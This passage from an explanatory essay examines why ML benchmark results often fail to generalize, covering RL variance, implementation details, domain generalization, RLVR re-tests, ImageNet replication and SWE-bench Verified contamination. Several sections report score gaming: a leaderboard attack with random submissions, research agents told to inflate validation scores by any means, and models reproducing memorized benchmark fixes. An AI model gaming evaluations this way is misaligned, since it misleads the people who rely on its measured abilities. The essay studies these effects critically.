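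The IQM uses half of all the scores, so it varies less between sets of runs than the median does. But it discards the lowest scores, which is a drawback when assessing a generality claim. An algorithm that scores 0 on a fifth of the tasks and 1 on the rest has an IQM of 1. A failure like DreamerV3's zero on Deep Sea may therefore not show up in the IQM.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) looked at those failures directly in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, running PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. A confidence interval around the average wouldn't show this, because the interval shrinks as researchers add runs while the failure rate stays the same. SAC varied less than PPO. Adding normalization layers to the networks made PPO more consistent but hardly affected SAC.

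At least one misleading comparison in the Atari study came from a difference in scoring rules rather than from chance, so running more seeds would not have exposed it. The paper on CURL, one of the five algorithms, reported the maximum score over several evaluations, while DER's score was its performance at the end of training. CURL appeared to be better, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER came out far ahead of CURL's published result.

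### The same algorithm in different code

Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO from three public codebases, with the same hyperparameters wherever the code allowed it. These are average returns over five runs:

| Code | Hopper (a hopping robot) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| The original TRPO code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

A researcher who needed TRPO as a baseline on HalfCheetah could have downloaded an implementation that scored 1,939 or one that scored 205, and accurately called either one TRPO. No codebase was consistently the worst, since OpenAI Baselines did best on Hopper.

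Other small decisions had large effects. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah when the network that chooses actions had two layers of 64 units. With layers of 400 and 300 units, a size that other papers used, it scored 61 and −1,180. The larger network changed its behaviour about 33 times as much at each update, so it probably needed a lower learning rate. The drop therefore shows the effect of changing network size alone, and retuning the other settings might have prevented much of it.

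Henderson and colleagues multiplied every reward by a constant when training DDPG, another robot-control algorithm. This doesn't change which behaviour is best, but in the HalfCheetah environment the agent failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. The effect differed between environments.

### How much of PPO's lead came from details

The comparison between PPO and TRPO is the clearest case of code details changing the explanation of a result. Both algorithms improve the agent's policy in limited steps, because one large step can ruin it. TRPO calculates an explicit limit on the size of each step. PPO, its successor, needs less computation. It clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, so that pushing the ratio past a set range brings no further benefit. Researchers generally credited this clipping for PPO's better scores.

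*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine other differences in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. One rescales the agent's observations so that each input has a mean of zero and a variance of one. Another divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running total of recent rewards. A third gradually lowers the learning rate during training. None of these depends on clipping, and they also work with TRPO.

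That made a fair test possible. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without the details, using at least 80 agents for each average:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

A paper would normally have compared PPO with the details against TRPO without them, and PPO would have led by 501 on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the details, PPO's lead shrinks by about half on Walker2d, to 242, and by 90% on Hopper, to 47. On Humanoid, TRPO leads by 224.

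The Humanoid result may make TRPO look better than it is, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and added a new one, while PPO used only its standard set. Comparing the two algorithms without any of these details avoids this problem, and the gaps are also small, at −56, 99 and 88.

They also removed the clipping from PPO and tuned the implementation details instead. This version scored slightly higher than standard PPO on Humanoid (831) but clearly lower on Walker2d (2,867). So clipping may help, but much less than people had assumed.

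### Fifty choices at once

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, wrote a single program with more than 50 such choices as options and trained over 250,000 agents in five simulated robot environments. Picking every option at random produced agents that learned almost nothing, so the researchers varied one group of related options at a time and kept the others at values known to work.

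The starting weights of the network that picks actions were one of the most important choices, though papers rarely mention them. When the weights in the last layer are made 100 times smaller, an untrained robot begins with small movements centred on zero, whatever it observes. Smaller weights in that layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%.

Some of PPO's standard details turned out to be useless or harmful. The original code also clips changes in the network that predicts returns, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this hurt performance at every threshold they tried. Rescaling that network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly harmful on Walker2d, and they weren't sure why. A detail like this is a problem for a fixed-configuration claim, because its best setting depends on the environment and it may not appear in the hyperparameter table.

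PPO's formula for updating the policy still did better than five alternatives in four of the five environments. TRPO wasn't among the alternatives, so this result doesn't directly contradict Engstrom and colleagues. The two formulas that don't limit the size of a policy change did worst. Together, the studies suggest that having some limit matters a lot and that PPO's way of setting it matters much less.

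Implementations of the same algorithm are still not interchangeable, although researchers have known about these problems for years. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compares five popular implementations of PPO on 56 environments. Three reached superhuman performance in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. A claim that PPO reaches superhuman performance in half of trials would therefore be true or badly wrong depending on the implementation.

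### Ordinary training as a fair baseline

Some methods are explicitly designed to make models more general. In domain generalization, researchers train an image classifier on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and test it on one it has never seen, such as cartoons. By 2020 researchers had developed dozens of algorithms specifically for this.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare eight domain generalization algorithms with ordinary training, which pools the images from all the training domains and minimizes the average error. Every algorithm got the same networks, the same image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and the same amount of tuning, 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

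Averaged over seven datasets, ordinary training scored 67.0%, while the best special algorithm scored 67.2% and the worst 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list them. On the dataset with photographs and cartoons, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspect that ordinary training did better because they used a bigger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, plus extra training data in one dataset. This suggests that earlier methods designed to generalize had been compared with a poorly set up baseline.

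They don't conclude that the special algorithms can never help. Some of the datasets may leave little room for improvement, since it isn't obvious that a classifier should recognize cartoons after seeing only realistic images.

### Choosing a model for a domain nobody has seen

Tuning produces many candidate models, and researchers have to pick one. In ordinary machine learning, they can simply choose the model that does best on held-out data. In domain generalization, the held-out data comes from the training domains, so the model that does best on it may not do best in the new domain.

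Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules for choosing settings. The first uses held-back data from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the domain left out. The third uses data from the test domain. They call this third rule an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

The choice of rule mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the colour gives a clue to the label but the meaning of the clue changes between domains. IRM is an algorithm designed for such cases, and it looks for features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere:

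| Rule for choosing the model | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary training, all seven | IRM, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM leads by almost 12 points when researchers use the test domain to select a model, but has no lead when they use held-back training data. A plausible reason is that colour is a useful clue in the training domains, so a model that relies on it does well on held-back data from them. A model that has learned to ignore colour does worse on that data, so researchers reject it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives a similar explanation for why validation and test results disagree.

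The oracle result shows that IRM can produce a good model for the new domain, much as a reconfigured-algorithm claim means that good settings exist. It can't show that anyone would find that model without data from the new domain. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose the model.

Leaving out one domain at a time did worse than using held-back data, even though it seems to imitate the real problem best. For ordinary training, about four fifths of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, so the gap is weak evidence against leaving out one domain at a time in general.

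### Reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

Since early 2025, similar re-runs have tested claims about language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes solutions to problems, mostly in mathematics and code, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful kinds of solution more likely. Many groups reported large gains from this method on small open models.

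*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested these models under standard conditions, partly because the test scores were noisy. AIME, a mathematics competition that many papers used, has 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same trained model can score differently each time it takes the test. Over 20 test seeds, the standard deviation was 5 to 15 points. Changing only the computer cluster moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points.

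They used the same software for every model, tuned the sampling settings for each one, and averaged ten seeds on the smallest tests. These are some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning, in percent:

| Model after training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
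| DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

The first three started from a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, despite originally reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. Of the models with this starting point, they count only DeepScaleR as a robust success.

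The 7B models in the table started from base models without that preparation, and their gains were often large. All except Open Reasoner Zero still fell short of what the base models' makers had achieved with ordinary instruction tuning.

Some of STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 may be real even though it wasn't statistically significant, because an average over ten seeds varies only about a third as much as a single run. But the model gained less than 2 points on each of the other five tests, and extra seeds can't correct for chance in which 30 questions the exam contained. Oat-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024 vanished on the 2025 exam, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Models trained on worked solutions from larger models held up better. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% and 26.0% on the two exams, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model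 it built on.

These were small models from the first months of a new technique, so the results are weak evidence about today's largest systems. Later studies agree that some gains are real and that unfair comparisons inflated others. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared once the trained model and the baseline had the same budget, prompts and dataset version, but still concludes that the method works.

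*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question, with a simpler baseline that trains the model on its own correct answers. Even with the baseline tuned and both methods given the same prompts, GRPO won by 10.9 points, and it won with all three seeds. On harder problems of a different kind, its lead was 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 8.5, so it's unclear how much of the advantage carries over to other kinds of problems.

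Differences between variants of GRPO look less solid. The many named variants each change only one or two of the same five components, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests four variants on a model with a billion parameters. Their accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Changing the prompt mattered far more. Training more than doubled accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely helped when it contained only the question. The experiment was short and used two seeds, so longer training might separate the variants.

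### When the result holds up but the explanation doesn't

When other people re-ran Open-RS and PPO, the Open-RS gains failed to reproduce, so there was no reliable improvement to generalize from. PPO's scores did reproduce, but most of its lead came from details in the code rather than from clipping, which had been the original explanation.

A failed reproduction removes a piece of evidence for any kind of claim. Finding a different cause for a gain bears more directly on generality, because the gain will recur only where that cause is present. A broad claim can survive such a finding. The standard PPO code includes the implementation details, so the claim that this package works on many robots is unharmed, but people who add only the clipping to their own program should expect much less. Similarly, in domain generalization, larger networks and better augmentation probably do help in new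 domains, but they also help ordinary training.

A new explanation of the results can also undermine most of a generality claim, even when every reported number is correct. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied models trained on mathematics that also seemed to improve on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Such tests are scored using an answer extractor, a program that searches for the answer in the model's text. Several extractors look first, or only, inside a box, which is mathematical formatting that models often put around a final answer. A model might end with "The correct answer is B" before training and with the letter B in a box after training. Some extractors would mark the first response wrong and the second right.

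Lyu scored the same outputs twice, with extractors from public code and with one that accepts a clearly stated answer in either form. For four pairs of 7B models, before and after training, the public extractors showed an average gain of 22.5 points. The more flexible one showed 4.0. The share of the gain that came from format was therefore

(22.5 − 4.0) / 22.5 ≈ 82%

When independent language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%. It was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box.

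Putting answers in a box when asked is a skill that helps anyone whose software reads the box, but not a person who reads the answer directly. It is also much narrower than reasoning better about other subjects. Lyu generated the outputs and chose which extractors to apply to which tests, so the 82% figure doesn't correct any published score. The figure also doesn't hold for every model. In a 32B pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because the untrained model already put its answers in a box when asked.

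## Fresh test sets: how far benchmark scores survive a new test

Researchers can explain a score by re-running a method on its original test, but the score may still depend on that test's particular questions or environments. Benchmark overfitting means gains on one benchmark that do not carry over to new tests of the same ability. The direct check is to build a second, held-out test of the same kind and compare the scores. Researchers have done this for photographs, prediction contests, video games and arithmetic, and the results varied.

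### What the mathematics guarantees

Suppose a team settles on k methods in advance and scores each of them on n test items. The items are independent random draws from whatever population the team cares about, and each gives a score from 0 to 1. For a single method, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured average misses the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k methods, the chance that at least one misses by that much is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two steps into a single limit of 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

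ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured averages lie within ε of the truth. These are the values of ε in percentage points for δ = 0.05:

| Methods compared | 10,000 test items | 57 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 39 |

The number of items matters much more than the number of methods, which enters the bound only through a logarithm. A team would need about 2,100 environments to guarantee that the measured scores of 1,000 methods are all within 5 points of their true scores.

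This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors are smaller. If a method's scores vary between environments with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 57 environments is typically off by about 4 points. The highest-scoring of many methods tends to be off by more, because part of its lead is luck.

The right-hand column counts environments rather than episodes because the claim is about environments. An agent that plays 1,000 episodes of each of 57 games produces 57,000 scores, but they only measure how well it plays those 57 games. Estimating how well the method would do on another game requires knowing how much its scores vary from game to game, and the sample size for that is 57. The sample is even smaller for a claim about whole domains, since DreamerV3's roughly 150 tasks came from only a handful of families.

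The formula also assumes that the environments are a random sample. Nobody has a list of all domains to sample from, so researchers pick environments by hand, usually familiar ones with working software. The guarantee then covers only environments that people would pick in the same way. Adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the average across such environments, but a forecaster may need the average across a different set.

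### When scores guide the next attempt

Researchers seldom fix their methods in advance. They look at a score, change something and test again on the same items, a practice called adaptive reuse. A simple trick shows how much this can distort scores in the worst case.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers and sees each list's score. About half the lists score slightly above 50%. The contestant reverses every answer in the rest, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%, and then submits the most common answer to each question across all 1,000 lists. This final submission should score about 60%, although the contestant would still get 50% on new questions. The error is 10 points instead of the 2.3 in the table because the final submission depended on the earlier scores.

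Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard rule, the Ladder, that limits this. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of 2 points, the contestant with the random lists would see roughly 50% every time and learn almost nothing, because the scores of random lists rarely differ by that much on 10,000 questions.

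With a 2-point margin, a record can improve at most about 50 times. The general proof uses this to limit how many different histories of feedback a contestant could see, and Blum and Hardt apply the k-methods argument to all of them at once. The worst-case error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root. The Ladder guarantees the accuracy only of the best score so far, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in it that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

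Some real benchmarks are small and heavily used. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), by 2024 people had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of ARC, an abstract-reasoning test, and the organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The formula gives 25 points for those numbers, even if nobody had used an earlier score to adjust a submission.

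### New photographs for an old benchmark

ImageNet is a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade, so any serious overfitting from adaptive reuse should have shown up there. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and paid online workers to pick out those that showed each category. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

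Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Each point gained on an old test came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If later models had improved by fitting the old test images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply a little harder. Each image had a selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked it for its category. They made three test sets from the same pool of photographs by using this number differently, and checked the labels in all three:

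| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those above 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the first set. The 14-point difference between the first set and the last is about as large as the difference between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few others of similar accuracy.

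They also describe a simple model of why a harder test would lower scores without changing the ranking. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and a classifier is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. Suppose difficulty follows a bell curve that is equally wide in both tests. Then moving to a harder test lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier, where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A shift of 0.34 fits their published scores well:

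| Classifier | Original test | New test | Predicted from a shift of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |

This doesn't prove that difficulty was the cause. Overfitting that lowered every model's score by about the same amount would look much the same, and Recht and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule it out.

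A later correction makes large overfitting less likely. Only about ten workers rated some images, so the selection frequencies were noisy, and an image whose selection frequency was too high by chance was harder than it appeared. Matching the two tests on these noisy frequencies can therefore make the new test harder than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

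The ranking of image classifiers was a much more reliable guide for forecasters than any single score. A claim such as "better than humans at recognizing images" depends on the score itself, which changed by more than ten points when researchers built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

### Public and private scores in 120 contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, offers a cleaner comparison because nobody has to rebuild the test. It splits each contest's test set in two, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification contests and found little or no overfitting. The evidence was less clear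 for the top submissions, but any effect there was typically small, for example less than 1 point of accuracy.

Most of the contests with big gaps had tiny test sets or splits that weren't random. One had 209 public and 209 private examples. In another, on decoding brain recordings, the organizers split test data from seven people by person. Splitting by person is closer to a test of generality than splitting at random, because a method can do worse on new people even if nobody overfitted to the old ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such differences between test data and new data may be a more pressing problem than reuse of the test set.

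*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, gives a more worrying picture, warning that contestants can easily overfit the public scores. However, some of its examples are the contests with the largest average gaps, so they show that overfitting happens but not that it is common.

### Why reuse did so little harm, and when it could do more

Successful methods may overfit so little because their descriptions are short. A researcher might look at hundreds of scores, but the resulting method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and an optimizer, and a list that short can hold little information about the quirks of the test set.

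*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this idea with AI agents that do machine learning research. An explorer agent tried up to several hundred versions of a method and saw a validation score for each. Another agent summarized the best strategy so far in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A fresh agent then had to rebuild the method from that summary and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code or any validation scores. In 38 of 41 cases across eight datasets, the rebuilt models matched the explorer's to within 5% or beat them.

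In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each attempt had beaten the record, which is a stricter version of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well as it had with full scores. Fifty attempts with seven records allow about 14 million different histories of feedback. Replacing k with that number, with an allowance for checking all seven records, gives a guarantee of 4.7 points for 5,000 test items. The same calculation gives 44 points for 57 environments, so simple methods don't make up for a small number of environments.

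Bertran and colleagues also deliberately induced overfitting. They gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. None of those 38 results survived a 128-token summary, while 58 of the other 64 did. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the held-out items came from the same datasets as the training items, so it is only weak evidence about whether a method that fits into 32 tokens also works in a different domain.

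The reassuring evidence also comes mostly from tests with one overall score, whereas papers that claim generality often report a score for each domain. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows why this could matter. If readers can weight the domains as they like, one submission may be the best at coding, another at translation and a third at some mixture. Far more submissions then set a record, and each record reveals a little about the hidden test items. With a fixed number of domains, the number of test items needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But when the number of domains is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the number of test items needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions, and the Ladder loses its advantage.

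They tried an attack on stored results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. It resembles the trick with random answer lists. The attacker submitted thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then combined them by majority vote. In one version the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, it saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had outdone across the board:

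| | Overall records only | Task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Trials in which the attacker wrongly came first | 49% | 95% |

The figures are averages over the four benchmarks. The attacker submitted 32,768 random systems on three of them, which ordinary developers don't do, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in normal work. But the good record of ImageNet and Kaggle is weaker evidence for a suite of separately reported domains than it first appears.

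### Unseen levels of the same game

In the image and Kaggle studies, the models at least never trained on the test items, but reinforcement learning researchers often train and score an agent in the same environment. The agent can then memorize that environment, even if the researchers are careful.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on a fixed set of levels from CoinRun, a platform game that can generate unlimited levels. They then tested the agents on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the training levels, and a gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

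Their follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), introduced ProcGen, the 16 games on which Hafner and colleagues later tested DreamerV3. In some of these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, much as in many Atari games. These agents got steadily further through the sequence but learned almost nothing that helped on new levels.

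These results damage a single-model claim more than a fixed-configuration claim, because a fixed-configuration agent trains again in each new environment. A high Atari score is reasonable evidence that an algorithm can learn that sort of game, but poor evidence that the trained agent could handle a redesigned level.

### Language models and new arithmetic problems

Language models learn from internet text that includes test questions and answers, so they may have trained on the test without anyone intending it. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was one of the most widely reported benchmarks when Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI examined it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write more than 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones on features such as the number of solution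 steps.

The largest drop in accuracy was 13 points in the paper's first version and 8 in a revised one. Some families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some of it was in their training data, although the correlation was moderate. Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. With about 1,200 problems, a difference of 2 or 3 points between the two tests could be chance.

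Leading models now solve nearly all problems at this level, so repeating the experiment on them would reveal little. The conditions that protected ImageNet from overfitting have also changed. Recht and colleagues suggested that overfitting may have stayed small because researchers trained similar networks on one fixed training set, which left them few really different models to choose from. Language model developers, however, choose their own training data and can do so with particular benchmarks in mind.

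Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt study the effect of training on a test's task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Suppose a developer adds thousands of multiple-choice exam questions to the training data, none of them from MMLU, the 57-subject exam. The model will probably do better on MMLU, though no answers have leaked and the developer has done nothing wrong. A fresh set of exam questions would not reveal the effect of this training, because it prepares the model for those questions too. If answers had leaked, the score should fall when the questions change.

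Their remedy is to give every model the same extra training on relevant tasks before comparing them. After this extra training, newer models lost most of their apparent advantage over older ones trained with similar amounts of computation. Practising a kind of task gives a model real skill at it. But a generality claim is mostly about tasks the model wasn't prepared for, and once a developer has prepared a model for exam questions, a high exam score is weaker evidence of how well it will do on those tasks.

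### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

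One reason was faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark. In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the description. In another 26, they checked for features that weren't in the description. If none of the 82 could be passed from the description alone, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

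The other reason was that models had already seen some of the problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included both that parameter and the software version that introduced it.

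Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, but the two problems also make each other worse. A model that remembers a project can guess the function name that a faulty test requires, while a model that programs better but lacks that memory fails. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. It doesn't estimate how many points exposure adds, so this is a strong reason to ignore small differences between the top scores, but it gives little reason to doubt that models had become much better at programming since 2024. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes found some exposure, but much less, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

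### Looking for inflation across many benchmarks

If developers inflate scores on the benchmarks they publicize, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, checked this with a method that puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

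For this check, Ho and colleagues used benchmarks from 2024 or later. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had published a score on it, which gave 9 to compare with 10 others. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group. Since leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, the gap is between two and three months of progress. Differences of this size were fairly common when they regrouped the benchmarks at random. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale. They found no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting.

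With 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. If random differences follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units. The result is then compatible with anything from no advantage to one of 0.3 or 0.4 units, which is seven to nine months of progress. It is decent evidence that gaming doesn't account for most of the recent gains, but it doesn't show that developers don't game benchmarks. Even an advantage of 0.12 units would matter when comparing rival models, since the ten best were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

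Another limitation is that the equation is mainly sensitive to score inflation that differs between models. If every developer's training raised scores on a benchmark by a similar amount, the fit would treat that benchmark as easier and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged. Ho and colleagues also avoided models heavily optimized for a single benchmark. This was sensible for measuring overall progress, but it removed some of the most likely cases of gaming.

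*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much private test sets help, though they are the usual defence against overfitting. The researchers examined 60 language benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models. They divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its estimated standard error to get R, then calculated exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five are practically tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

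However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If keeping a test private halved the chance of saturation, from 50% to 25%, at least two of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and private benchmarks would then appear no less saturated than public ones. Saturation also doesn't necessarily imply overfitting, because the top models may be tied simply because they can all do the task.

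The count of 29 also depends on the choice of formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a test with n items had only √n items, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. For a test with 10,000 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, their index is 0.82, which they class as high saturation. With the actual number of items, it would be practically zero. They report that switching to the actual number left the order of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands.

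## Language models: the effect of the harness and of selective reporting

Most of the methods discussed so far train again in every new environment, but large language models usually don't. A developer trains one model, and the same weights are then tested on exams, programming tasks, websites and games. These results support a single-model claim, and nobody picks a new learning rate for each task.

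A language model only takes in text or images and produces text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, handles retries and parses its answers. People can write a different harness for every task, so the model's weights may stay the same across fifty domains while much of the system around them changes.

### One agent test, choice by choice

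ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and is not told the rules or the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). On each turn, the player presses a key or clicks on a cell. Most people need only a few minutes to solve a game, but the best models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

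Anyone who runs a model on these games has to make at least nine decisions:

| Decision | ARC Prize's choice | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What to tell the model | That it is playing a game and should win | Advice to explore before acting |
| How to show the grid | As text | As an image |
| What to keep between turns | The model's visible replies | Its private reasoning as well |
| Which tools to allow | None | A place to run code |
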